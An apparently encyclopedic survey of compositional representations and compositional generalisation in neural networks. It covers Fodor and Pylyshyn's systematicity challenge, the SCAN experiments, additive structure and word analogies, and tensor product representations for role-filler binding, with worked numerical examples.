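# Compositional structure in neural network representations and generalisation to new combinations

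## Compositional representations and compositional generalisation

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a list of numbers and computes its output from that list. The list is a compositional representation if its parts stand for features of the input and the same part recurs whenever the same feature does. For example, the lists for a red circle and a red square might share a component for "red". Compositional generalisation is a property of the network's behaviour. A network has it if it gives correct answers on inputs that combine familiar parts that never occurred together in its training. Many researchers have expected networks with one of these properties to have the other. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether neural networks can have either.

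### From inputs to vectors

A network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training is the gradual adjustment of the weights until the outputs come out right. A layer is a group of units that work side by side on the same inputs, so a layer of 200 units produces 200 numbers. In symbols, a layer turns its input x into

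h = σ(Wx + b),

where W holds the weights, b is a list of constants and σ is the non-linear function. The next layer takes h as its input.

The list h is the network's representation of the input at that layer, also called a vector or an embedding. Language models split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a vector for each token at each layer, so one has to specify both the layer and the token to identify a vector. In *Information Structure in Mappings*, Conklin (2025) describes networks as mappings from inputs to vectors that keep enough information for the task.

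In some networks, an encoder converts the whole input into a single vector, and a decoder produces the output from that vector alone. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained ten such networks to reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. All ten correctly reversed every list in a test set they had not seen in training. The vector for each list must therefore have carried both the letters and their order.

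Researchers can't tell what information a vector carries by looking at its numbers, so they often use a linear probe, a small classifier trained on a network's vectors after the network has been trained. To probe for colour, a researcher collects a layer's vectors for inputs whose colour is known. The researcher then fits a weight vector w and a constant b for each colour, so that the score w·h + b for a vector h is highest for the correct colour. If the probe also works on vectors left out of the fitting, colour is linearly decodable from that layer.

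A successful probe does not establish that the rest of the network uses the information it decodes, or that the vectors have reusable parts. Suppose a network gave each of nine coloured shapes its own arbitrary vector, with nothing in common between the vectors for red shapes. With enough dimensions, a linear probe fitted to all nine could still sort them by colour perfectly.

### A grid with missing cells

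Take images that vary in two ways, colour and shape. Each way of varying is a concept, and each setting of it, such as red, is a concept value. Three colours and three shapes give nine combinations, of which a researcher might use six for training and hold back three:

| | circle | square | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | training | training | unseen |
| **green** | training | unseen | training |
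| **blue** | unseen | training | training |

The six cells marked "training" are the training support, regardless of how many images each contributes. Every colour and every shape appears in these cells, so a red triangle is new only as a pairing. A network that correctly names the colour and shape in the three unseen cells generalises compositionally on this grid.

With nine cells, one could train on every combination, but this quickly becomes impractical as concepts are added. A third concept with three values, such as size, brings the number of combinations to 27, and ten such concepts give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations from only 30 concept values. In general, k concepts with n values each yield nᵏ combinations from nk values, and a system that stores an answer for every combination needs a table with nᵏ entries.

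Behaviour on familiar cases does not distinguish such a table from a system that works with parts. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a toy language whose ten names and ten predicates form a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned a hundred separate sentence meanings, and another might have learned twenty word meanings and a rule for joining them. Both behave alike on the hundred sentences. If a new name is then introduced in a single sentence, the second speaker can also understand it with the other nine predicates, while the first has no basis for doing so. Nearly all behavioural tests of compositional generalisation rest on this idea. The alternative, which Evans also allowed in principle, is to examine the speaker's internal workings.

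Looking inside a network and testing its behaviour can lead to different conclusions. On the grid, the vector for a red triangle might be exactly what one would predict from a "red" part and a "triangle" part, while the later layers have learned a separate response to each of the six training cells and produce nonsense for a seventh. Conversely, a network might answer correctly in every cell even though its vectors do not split neatly into parts. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) summarises earlier work as showing that compositional representations are necessary but not sufficient for compositional behaviour. The claim of necessity is harder to assess because it depends on what counts as a part of a vector.

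### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The best-known case against neural networks on this score dates from 1988. Its targets were the connectionists, psychologists and computer scientists who proposed networks of simple units as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone able to think that John loves Mary is also able to think that Mary loves John.
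2. Mental representations with constituents explain this. If both thoughts contain the same three parts in different arrangements, the capacity for one brings the capacity for the other.
3. Connectionist representations have no constituents. A link between two units means only that one sends activation to the other, and never that one is a part of the other.
4. So the mind, at the level where it represents things, is not a connectionist network.

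An obvious reply to the third premise is to give the network features that include the role, such as John-as-subject and Mary-as-object. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this reply. Suppose someone believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. The features are John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient, and the same set fits the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Finer features, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, would distinguish the two beliefs, but the network would then need about as many primitive features as the language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

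They accepted that networks can process symbols, since one can build a computer out of such units and run any symbolic program on it. But they argued that the symbolic program would then explain the thinking, and the network would merely be the hardware.

Russin and colleagues review the replies. The philosopher David Chalmers objected that the argument rests on basic features of networks, which a network that implements a symbolic system also has, so the argument would imply that even that system lacks systematicity. Paul Smolensky challenged the third premise by constructing vectors that have constituents, known as tensor product representations. This showed that such vectors are possible, but left open whether ordinary training would produce them or the behaviour that is supposed to accompany them.

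### The SCAN experiment

Thirty years after the challenge, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested modern networks on the behavioural half of it in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They built SCAN, a small artificial language of commands that the network must translate into sequences of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The language has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 commands, each with a single correct translation.

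They trained recurrent encoder-decoder networks, which read a command word by word. They tried 180 configurations, with five training runs each, so one unlucky choice of size or settings is unlikely to explain a failure. Each experiment divided the commands into training and test sets differently. The accuracies below are from the best configuration for each division, and the set sizes come from *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019), a later attempt to solve the task.

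| Division | What is new in the test | Training / test examples | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | nothing systematic | 16,728 / 4,182 | 99.8% |
| Length | outputs of 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 16,990 / 3,920 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "turn left" inside longer commands | 21,890 / 1,208 | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "jump" inside longer commands | 14,670 / 7,706 | 1.2% |

In each of the last two divisions, one command appears in the training set only on its own, repeated until it makes up about a tenth of the examples. All the other verbs appear in every kind of construction. A person who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" has no trouble with "jump twice", but the networks almost always got it wrong.

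The task was not simply too hard, because under the random division one network trained on only 4% of the commands, fewer than a thousand, translated about 93% of the rest correctly. The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" is more revealing. In training, the action JUMP occurs only in the translation of "jump", whereas LTURN also occurs in the translations of "walk left" and many other commands, which give plenty of evidence about how it combines with other actions.

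Lake and Baroni also compared the encoder's vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The nearest neighbours of "run" were "look" at 0.73 and "walk" at 0.65, while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at 0.15. The vector for "jump" was not close to any other, and what the network had learned to do with vectors near "run" and "walk" did not carry over to it. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up study, confirmed the failure.

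When Lake and Baroni added some composed "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the rest rose gradually, from 38.3% with eight added commands to 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. They took this as a sign that the networks were not extracting a rule, since a rule for "twice" should apply to a new verb at once or not at all.

The networks fail differently on the length division. Every word and construction in the test is familiar, but the networks begin to fail when outputs are only slightly longer than those in training. This is partly because they end their outputs at the wrong point. Forcing the best network to produce an output of the right length raised its accuracy from 20.8% to 60.2%.

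### What has happened on SCAN since

Several quite different methods have succeeded on the "jump" division. One method, described by Russin and colleagues, changes the network so that it has two separate streams. One stream selects which word to attend to, and the other translates that word into an action. The first version reached 78.4% accuracy, and a closely related design reached 98.8%. Because these designs build in the separation of structure from content that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked, they provide little evidence about what an ordinary network can learn.

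A second method changes only the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a long series of small tasks. The meanings of the words kept changing, so the network had to work them out from the examples supplied with each task instead of memorising them. Its error rate on the "jump" division was 0.22%, against 99.27% for the same architecture with ordinary training, but it got everything wrong on the length division. The study also tested people on a similar task with invented words, and they gave the exact answer 80.7% of the time.

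The simplest change that helped standard networks generalise to "jump" was adding more verbs. SCAN has only three verbs that behave like "jump" and appear freely in training. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added invented verbs without enlarging the training set, and still showed "jump" only in isolation. With enough verbs, standard networks became nearly perfect on the original test, and the vector for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs. To test whether this move matters, Patel and colleagues trained a transformer on a version of SCAN with 50 verbs, then continued training on the original data. The network generalised very poorly if all its weights could change in the second stage, but almost perfectly if the encoder and decoder were frozen and only the word vectors and output layer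 could change. This suggests that the position of the vector does matter. They interpret the result to mean that the frozen layers already held the rules, and "jump" only needed a vector in the right place.

Moisio and colleagues have since measured the effect across 120 training sets of roughly equal size. Their transformers got around 0 to 3% right on a held-out verb when the training set contained few verbs, and between 60 and 90% when it contained many. Accuracy on new constructions likewise rose with the number of constructions in the training set.

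These results overturn the conclusion that standard networks cannot generalise in this way, but they do not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an architecture that guarantees systematicity. Russin and colleagues cite Robert Hadley's reply that this demand is too strong, since one can also program a symbolic system to be unsystematic. If Hadley is right, the remaining questions are which training data lead a network to a systematic solution and how the network implements that solution internally.

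Generalising to greater length has been harder. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) got 99.7% on SCAN's length division from a language model with no further training. Their prompts gave examples of splitting a long command into short ones, plus 14 worked translations, and the model then built up its answer piece by piece. With the worked translations alone, it scored about 16%. The prompting experiment tested something different from the original one, because the model had already trained on a vast body of text and code, and the prompt supplied the method of decomposition. Models trained on the SCAN examples themselves still have difficulty with length. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compared training on correct answers with training by reward.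 Reward worked better, but accuracy fell under both as outputs grew longer.

Outside such tests, the doubt is now hard to reconcile with what networks can do. McCoy and colleagues point out that the strongest AI systems are now neural networks, and that they excel at mathematics, code and language, the domains that researchers had traditionally modelled with symbols. Nobody built constituents into these systems. Yet 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same symbols and have different answers, so a network that gets both right must somehow keep track of the order of the numbers using only vectors.

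## Additive structure: a vector as a sum of its parts

The simplest way to build a vector from reusable parts is to add them up. In the grid of coloured shapes, "red" would be one vector and "triangle" another, and the network's vector for a red triangle would be their sum. Write c = (c₁, …, c_k) for a combination of k concept values, such as (red, triangle), and z_c for the vector the network computes for it. If many inputs share a combination, z_c is usually the average of their vectors. The vectors have additive structure if there is a vector u for every concept value such that

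z_c = u_{1,c₁} + u_{2,c₂} + … + u_{k,c_k}

for every combination c. Here u_{1,c₁} is the part for the value of the first concept, and so on. Some papers call this property linear factorisation. With n values per concept, nk parts are therefore enough to account for all nᵏ vectors.

Most sets of vectors are not additive. Trager, Perera and colleagues proved in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) that additive vectors for k attributes with n values each span at most 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions. For the grid of three colours and three shapes, the limit is five dimensions, whereas nine arbitrary vectors would normally span nine.

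The parts are not unique as defined, because adding the same vector to every colour part and subtracting it from every shape part leaves all the sums unchanged. The usual remedy is to add a constant vector u₀ to the equation and require the parts of each concept to sum to zero, which leaves only one solution. The part for "red" then depends on which other colours are in the set.

### The parallelogram rule and word analogies

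If the vectors are additive, subtracting the vector for a red square from that for a red circle cancels the red part and leaves u_circle − u_square. The same subtraction with green shapes gives the same result, so the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram. Conversely, if changing one concept value always shifts the vector by the same amount, whatever the other values are, then the vectors are additive. This is because we can reach any combination from a fixed starting combination by changing one value at a time, so its vector is the starting vector plus the shifts.

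Rearranging the rule gives a prediction for a missing cell:

z_(red, triangle) = z_(red, circle) − z_(green, circle) + z_(green, triangle).

All three combinations on the right-hand side are in the training support of the earlier grid, and similar equations give the green square and the blue circle. If the whole grid is additive, the six training cells therefore determine the other three vectors. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained network produces those vectors.

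The parallelogram rule became famous through word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives every word a single vector based on the words that occur near it. Its inventors reported that king − man + woman is close to queen. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) points out that cognitive scientists had already proposed parallelograms as a model of analogy. The paper compares the model with human judgements and finds that the model fits some relations better than others.

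The standard test takes a pair of words, a and a\*, and a third word, b, and checks whether the word vector nearest to b + a\* − a, by cosine similarity, belongs to the right partner, b\*. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that passing this test is weak evidence for the parallelogram rule. Researchers normally exclude a, a\* and b from the possible answers. When Linzen allowed them, the nearest word was b in 93% of cases and a\* in another 5%.

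Even with the exclusion, a word can pass the test just by being close to its partner. For plurals, Linzen got 70% right by ignoring a and a\* and choosing the nearest neighbour of b, and 45% right by subtracting the offset instead of adding it. Accuracy also fell from 69% when going from US cities to their states to 17% when going from states to cities, though reversing the questions should make no difference if the offset is consistent. A single offset could not be exactly right for this relation, because two cities in the same state would then need identical vectors.

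These results leave open whether the vectors lack the structure or the test measures it badly. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, argued mainly for the second explanation. They also pointed out that if all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, the offset from France to London will resemble the offset from China to Ottawa, although neither pair is correct. To control for this, they compared the offsets of correct pairs with those of shuffled pairs from the same relation. Across forty relations with up to fifty pairs each, several popular sets of word vectors did show more parallel offsets for the correct pairs. The effect is small, however. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) reports that the offsets of matching pairs are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though more parallel than chance would predict.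 Word vectors thus have some additive structure, but each word also has a large component of its own, which is not surprising given that "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender.

### Recovering the parts and measuring the fit

With a designed grid, researchers can estimate the parts by averaging. Take two colours, two shapes and vectors with only two coordinates:

| | circle | square |
|---|---|---|
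| **red** | (3, 1) | (3, 5) |
| **green** | (7, 1) | (7, 5) |

The average of all four vectors is u₀ = (5, 3). The two red vectors average (3, 3), so the red part is (3, 3) − (5, 3) = (−2, 0), and the green part is (2, 0). In the same way, the circle part is (0, −2) and the square part is (0, 2). Adding u₀, green and square gives (5, 3) + (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (7, 5), which is the green square's vector in the table. The sums for the other three cells also match the table exactly.

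The method works because the shape parts sum to zero, so averaging over all shapes cancels them. Trager and colleagues proved that if the vectors are not additive, the averages still give the closest additive approximation in squared distance. Both results require a complete grid. If the red triangle is missing, the circle and square parts don't cancel in the average of the red vectors, and one has to solve for all the parts together by least squares.

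The usual measure of fit is R². If ẑ_c is the sum of the estimated parts and z̄ the average of all the vectors, then

R² = 1 − Σ‖z_c − ẑ_c‖² / Σ‖z_c − z̄‖²,

where both sums run over all combinations. The table above has an R² of 1. Now move the green square from (7, 5) to (9, 5). The parallelogram rule still predicts (7, 5), so it is wrong by 2, which is half the distance between a red circle and a green one. But the new averages spread this discrepancy over the four cells, each of which is now off by only 0.5. The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared distances from the mean to 43, so R² = 1 − 1/43, or about 0.98.

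R² compares the errors with the total spread of the vectors, so it can be near 1 even when the vectors depart considerably from additivity. The problem is worse if the vectors are much more spread out in one direction than in the others. Suppose the red circle is at (30, 1), the red square at (30, 5), the green circle at (70, 5) and the green square at (70, 1). The first coordinate gives the colour. Going from circle to square raises the second coordinate for red and lowers it equally for green, so the estimated shape parts are both zero. R² is still 0.99, because the large differences in colour make up nearly all the spread.

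Researchers therefore often whiten the space first, which means transforming it so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. In this example, whitening lowers R² to 0.5, because one of two equally important directions is additive and the other is not at all. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give a similar example with noise, in which R² falls from 0.991 to 0.564. Before whitening, they also discard the directions that linear probes for the labelled concepts do not use. Exactly additive vectors keep an R² of 1 under whitening. Whitening does not correct every misleading score, though. In the example with (9, 5), R² is 0.98 after whitening.

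The score also depends on the size of the grid. The four vectors in a two-by-two grid have three independent differences from their mean, and additive parts can fit two of them, so even random vectors would score about 0.67. For a ten-by-ten grid, the same calculation gives 18/99, or about 0.18. An R² of 0.5 would therefore be unimpressive on a two-by-two grid but substantial on a ten-by-ten grid.

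A stricter test is to predict vectors that were not used to estimate the parts. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, applied this test to sentences, words and the users of a film-rating site. Their 2,458 sentences came from dialogues with a digital assistant, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts, such as location or genre. They averaged the sentence vectors for each of the 90 label combinations. Then they left out one combination at a time, estimated the parts from the rest and compared the predicted vector with the real one. Across the different kinds of data, they found stronger additive structure later in training. In a transformer, it increased in the deeper layers and then declined near the top. They also note that sums cannot account for an expression like "hot dog", whose meaning does not come from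 the meanings of its words.

### "Ideal words" in a vision-language model

Trager and colleagues were among the first to apply this analysis to a large pretrained model. They studied CLIP, which has separate encoders for images and text, trained on captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. CLIP classifies an image by selecting the candidate caption whose vector has the largest inner product with the image's vector.

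The number of candidate captions of the form "an image of a [attribute] [object]" grows quickly. MIT-States, a dataset of objects in different states, requires 28,175. If the caption vectors are additive, the inner product of an image with a caption is the sum of one term for the attribute and one for the object, so 360 vectors are enough. Trager and colleagues computed these vectors by averaging the caption vectors that share an attribute or an object, and called them "ideal words". On MIT-States and UT Zappos, a dataset of shoe pictures, they compared the ideal words with the full set of captions and with the vectors of captions that mention only the attribute or only the object.

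| Vectors compared with the image | Correct pairs, MIT-States | Correct pairs, UT Zappos |
|---|---|---|
| one caption for every pair | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| captions with only an attribute or an object | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| ideal words | 11.5% | 10.8% |

Accuracy is low throughout, but replacing the full set of captions with sums raised it on one dataset and lowered it by 1.6 percentage points on the other. The ideal words also gave higher accuracy than the real words on both datasets. An average over many captions apparently captures what "wet" contributes to a phrase better than the vector for "wet" alone.

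The result does not show that the caption vectors are exactly additive. Trager and colleagues proved that the additive approximation gives the same answer for an image under a much weaker condition, which is that the model's preferred attribute does not depend on the object, and vice versa. The averages also included the captions for the test pairs, so the experiment measured how well the vectors compress, not how well the parts predict new combinations. Repeated words in the captions must explain some of the regularity, but they cannot explain all of it, because the vectors for "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" also formed roughly parallel edges.

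Averaging can also remove an unwanted concept. CLIP recognises hair colour in photographs of celebrities less reliably for some combinations of hair colour and gender than for others. Averaging the caption vectors over gender reduced the gap between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst combination from 14.9 to 1.6 percentage points. On pictures of birds against land or water, the same method narrowed the gap from 39.1 to 23.3 points, while a method designed for the purpose narrowed it to 15.7.

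The approximation leaves out how words in a phrase affect each other. In CLIP's text encoding of "green house", for example, "house" affects the contribution of "green", and images generated from the full phrase's vector reflected this. When Trager and colleagues instead gave the image generator the sum of the ideal words for "green" and "house", it drew houses that were green. The sum is more regular than the model's own vector, which may not be what a user wants.

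### Decodability, orthogonality and circles

Additive structure and linear decodability do not imply each other. With the green square at (9, 5), the vectors are no longer additive, but a probe can still read the colour perfectly from the first coordinate and the shape from the second. A probe only needs each vector to be on the right side of a boundary, and the vector can be anywhere on that side. Uselis and colleagues constructed sets of points that linear classifiers sort perfectly but that have an R² as low as 0.32. Vectors can also be additive without being decodable. If they have a single coordinate, to which red and circle each contribute 0 and green and square each contribute 1, they are exactly additive. But a red square and a green circle are then both at 1, so no probe can tell them apart.

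A further condition, orthogonality, requires the difference between any two colour parts to be at right angles to the difference between any two shape parts. In the first worked example, changing the colour moves the vector by (4, 0) and changing the shape moves it by (0, 4), so the condition holds. If the squares were at (5, 5) and (9, 5) instead, the vectors would still be additive, but changing the shape would move them by (2, 4), which is partly in the colour direction. The condition does not apply to parts of the same concept, such as red, green and blue. Uselis and colleagues measure orthogonality separately from R² in their survey of pretrained vision models.

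The features that add up to a network's vector can each have more than one dimension. Many researchers have assumed that vectors are sums of features and that each feature has a single direction, so that only its strength varies. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) keeps the first assumption but drops the second. It defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift of its space splits it into two features that are statistically independent or never active together. A circle is irreducible in this sense because knowing one coordinate of a point on it leaves only two possibilities for the other.

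Engels and colleagues searched for such features in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, using sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of vectors. They grouped dictionary entries that point in similar directions and examined the space that each group spans. In both models they found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle, and the months around another. Mistral 7B also uses the circle of days to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". In its early layers, changing the position on the circle to that of another day had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the layer's whole vector.

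A circle of this kind can be a single part in an additive structure. If p and q are two perpendicular vectors of length 1, r is the radius and the days are numbered d = 0 to 6, the part for a day is

u_day = r cos(2πd/7) p + r sin(2πd/7) q.

Additive structure only requires this part to be the same whatever the rest of the input is. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, came close to testing this in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They took tens of thousands of short excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day, and made seven versions of each by substituting the other days. The vectors for any one day were widely scattered, typically lying 0.65 times the radius of the circle from their centre. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together and largely preserved their arrangement. Subtracting the average of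 each excerpt's seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius. The vectors are therefore approximately the sum of a part for the context and a part for the day.

The two studies disagree about whether the circle represents continuous time. Engels and colleagues suggested that it does, after finding that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts but found that they were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. When they moved the vector halfway to the next day, the model's predicted departure time for a train changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the vector the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The evidence favours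 seven separate points over a continuous ring, which is consistent with an additive structure because the part of the sum that represents the day needs only seven values.

### Why a plain sum loses word order

Addition gives the same result in any order, so if a sentence's vector were the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. No later layer could then recover who is chasing whom. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, make the same point about lists of numbers, where 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would have the same vector.

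One can keep the sum by choosing "first number", "second number" and "third number" as the concepts, so that a 7 in second place has a different part from a 7 in third place. The parallelogram rule then predicts that the vector for 2, 1, 7 minus the vector for 3, 1, 0 plus the vector for 3, 5, 0 is the vector for 2, 5, 7. Zhang and McCoy tested such analogies on small networks they had trained to copy or reverse lists. They kept the lists from the question among the possible answers, whereas the usual test on words excludes the question's words. The nearest vector was the right one 99.2% of the time.

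For sentences, the corresponding concepts are subject, verb and object. "Cats" has one part as a subject and another as an object, and the definition of additive structure allows these two vectors to be unrelated. A network with unrelated parts could still represent both sentences about cats and dogs. But if it had received a new noun only as a subject, it would have no part for that noun as an object, unless it had a systematic way of making both parts from a single vector for the noun.

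## Role-filler binding: how a vector can encode who did what

To tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", a network has to bind each noun to a position in the sentence. This is an instance of what cognitive scientists call the binding problem, which they have mostly studied in the brain. The same problem arises with pictures, because a red circle with a green square has the same colours and shapes as a red square with a green circle.

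Paul Smolensky's 1987 tensor product representation (TPR) is a general solution. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as subject. Each filler and each role has one vector, which is the same wherever it occurs. Binding multiplies the filler's vector by the role's vector, and the sum of the bound pairs represents the whole structure.

### Binding and unbinding by hand

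The multiplication is the outer product. For a filler vector f and a role vector r, f ⊗ r is the matrix with the number f_a r_b in row a and column b. Take these vectors:

- cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1)
- subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1)

The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. Writing each matrix as a list of its rows, "cats chase dogs" becomes

cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]] = [[1, 0], [0, 1]],

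and "dogs chase cats" becomes

dogs ⊗ subject + cats ⊗ object = [[0, 0], [1, 0]] + [[0, 1], [0, 0]] = [[0, 1], [1, 0]].

The two sentences now have different representations, although both are sums. Multiplying a sentence's matrix by a role vector returns the noun in that role, an operation called unbinding. With the subject vector (1, 0), the first matrix gives (1, 0), which is cats, and the second gives (0, 1), which is dogs, so we can tell who is chasing. Multiplying by the object vector returns the other noun.

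Multiplying by the role vector works here because the two role vectors are at right angles and have length 1. If the object vector were (1, 1) instead, "Cats chase dogs" would be [[1, 0], [1, 1]], and multiplying by the subject vector would give (1, 1), a mixture of cats and dogs. We could still recover the subject by multiplying by (1, −1), which has an inner product of 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector. This gives (1, 0), or cats. In general, to unbind role j exactly, we need a vector u_j whose inner product is 1 with r_j and 0 with every other role vector. Such vectors exist for all the roles if and only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

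Three role vectors in two dimensions can't meet this condition. If the verb's role were (1, 1) and the subject and object kept their original vectors, a word in the verb role would have the same representation as that word in both the subject and object roles. With more dimensions, the interference between roles can be small enough to ignore, and McCoy and colleagues cite work in which unbinding remains accurate without full independence.

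Roles as coarse as agent and patient do not resolve every ambiguity. The two beliefs in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, about who loves and who hates whom, still get the same sum. Smolensky's formalism can separate them without a new primitive feature for every sentence, because it allows roles to have structure too. For example, the role "agent of the first clause" can be the product of a vector for "agent" and a vector for "first clause". However, the representation grows with each level of nesting, which multiplies the number of entries by the length of another role vector.

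### Turning the matrix into a network's vector

Networks compute vectors of a fixed length, and nothing in ordinary training would make their entries line up with the entries of such a matrix. McCoy and colleagues therefore use a linearly transformed TPR,

z = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + f_k ⊗ r_k) + b,

where W multiplies the matrix after its entries have gone into one long list, and b is a constant vector. W can shuffle, rotate, stretch or compress the list. Without it, a network whose vectors had 127 entries could hardly contain a TPR at all, since 127 is prime and either the fillers or the roles would need vectors of length 1. The constant b accounts for whatever all the inputs share, such as the word "the" in a fixed sentence pattern.

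If W compresses too much, it destroys information that unbinding needs. But the matrix is often much larger than necessary. Zhang and McCoy used matrices of 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries to describe vectors of 256 numbers, for lists of six symbols from a vocabulary of 20. By the bound on additive vectors given earlier, the matrices for these lists span at most 1 + 6 × 19 = 115 dimensions, so 256 numbers could in principle preserve all the information in them.

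Other researchers have designed binding schemes that avoid large matrices by keeping the result as short as the vectors that go into it. These schemes are known as vector symbolic architectures. Multiply-Add-Permute, for example, multiplies filler and role entry by entry. Holographic Reduced Representations use circular convolution, which for vectors of length 2 gives

(f₁r₁ + f₂r₂, f₁r₂ + f₂r₁).

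In both schemes, every entry of the result is a product of one filler entry and one role entry, or a sum of such products. The outer product already contains all these products, so a suitable W only has to pick some out and add them up. This is why McCoy and colleagues can describe all the major vector symbolic architectures as special cases of linearly transformed TPRs. (Binary Spatter Codes fit less neatly. They combine bits by "exclusive or", which amounts to multiplication if the bits are 1 and −1, but they also round the sum back to bits, and rounding is not linear.)

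With the vectors for cats and dogs, circular convolution gives (2, 0) for "cats chase dogs" and (0, 2) for "dogs chase cats", distinguishing them with two numbers instead of four. But "cats chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs" both come out as (1, 1). Designers make such collisions unlikely by using long random vectors. Because these schemes are related, a researcher can't tell from a good TPR fit which of them a trained network resembles most. McCoy and colleagues accept this because their hypothesis concerns what the schemes share, which is binding by multiplication and combination by addition.

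### What a TPR adds to additive structure

A linearly transformed TPR with a fixed set of roles always has additive structure. Because W is linear, it can act on each bound pair separately:

z = b + W(f₁ ⊗ r₁) + … + W(f_k ⊗ r_k).

This is the additive equation from the previous section, with roles as the concepts, fillers as the concept values, and W(f ⊗ r_i) as the part for filler f in role i. The parallelogram rule follows, because changing the second number in a list from 1 to 5 shifts the vector by W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r_2nd) whatever the other numbers are. Zhang and McCoy computed such shifts from fitted TPRs and used them to complete analogies for lists and sentences. These shifts worked at least as well as the usual differences between the network's own vectors. For the sentence model ModernBERT, the predicted shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the real ones.

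A TPR is additive, but it also relates the parts to one another. The parts for "cats" as a subject and "cats" as an object both come from the same vector, f_cats, through one linear map for subjects and another for objects. These two maps are the same for every noun, which provides the systematic connection that was missing at the end of the previous section. If filler vectors have ten dimensions, about ten suitable nouns that occur in both roles are enough to work out how subject parts correspond to object parts. That correspondence then predicts the object part of a noun that has appeared only as a subject.

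The prediction depends on the filler vectors having fewer dimensions than there are fillers. If there are as many filler dimensions as fillers and as many role dimensions as roles, we can give each filler and each role its own vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Every filler-role pair then gets its own entry in the matrix, and the column of W that multiplies this entry can be any vector. The formula can therefore reproduce any additive structure, including one where the two parts for "cats" have nothing in common, so a good fit alone is no evidence of reuse. To test for reuse, researchers have to leave some filler-role pairs out of the fitting and predict them.

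*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. The model was trained only on game records, but linear probes can read the state of the board from its vectors with 99% accuracy. These probes use 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states (empty, current player's piece, opponent's piece). Lee and colleagues trained a different probe, with one vector per square and one per state. It turns the model's vector into a matrix and scores each combination by multiplying the matrix by the square's vector and the state's vector.

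When the square vectors had 64 dimensions, the probe was just the 192 directions written in another form. With 52 dimensions for squares and two for states, it had too few dimensions to reproduce them all exactly, but it still reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as the linear probes. Compressing the 192 directions to the same number of parameters with a standard method gave only 85% accuracy.

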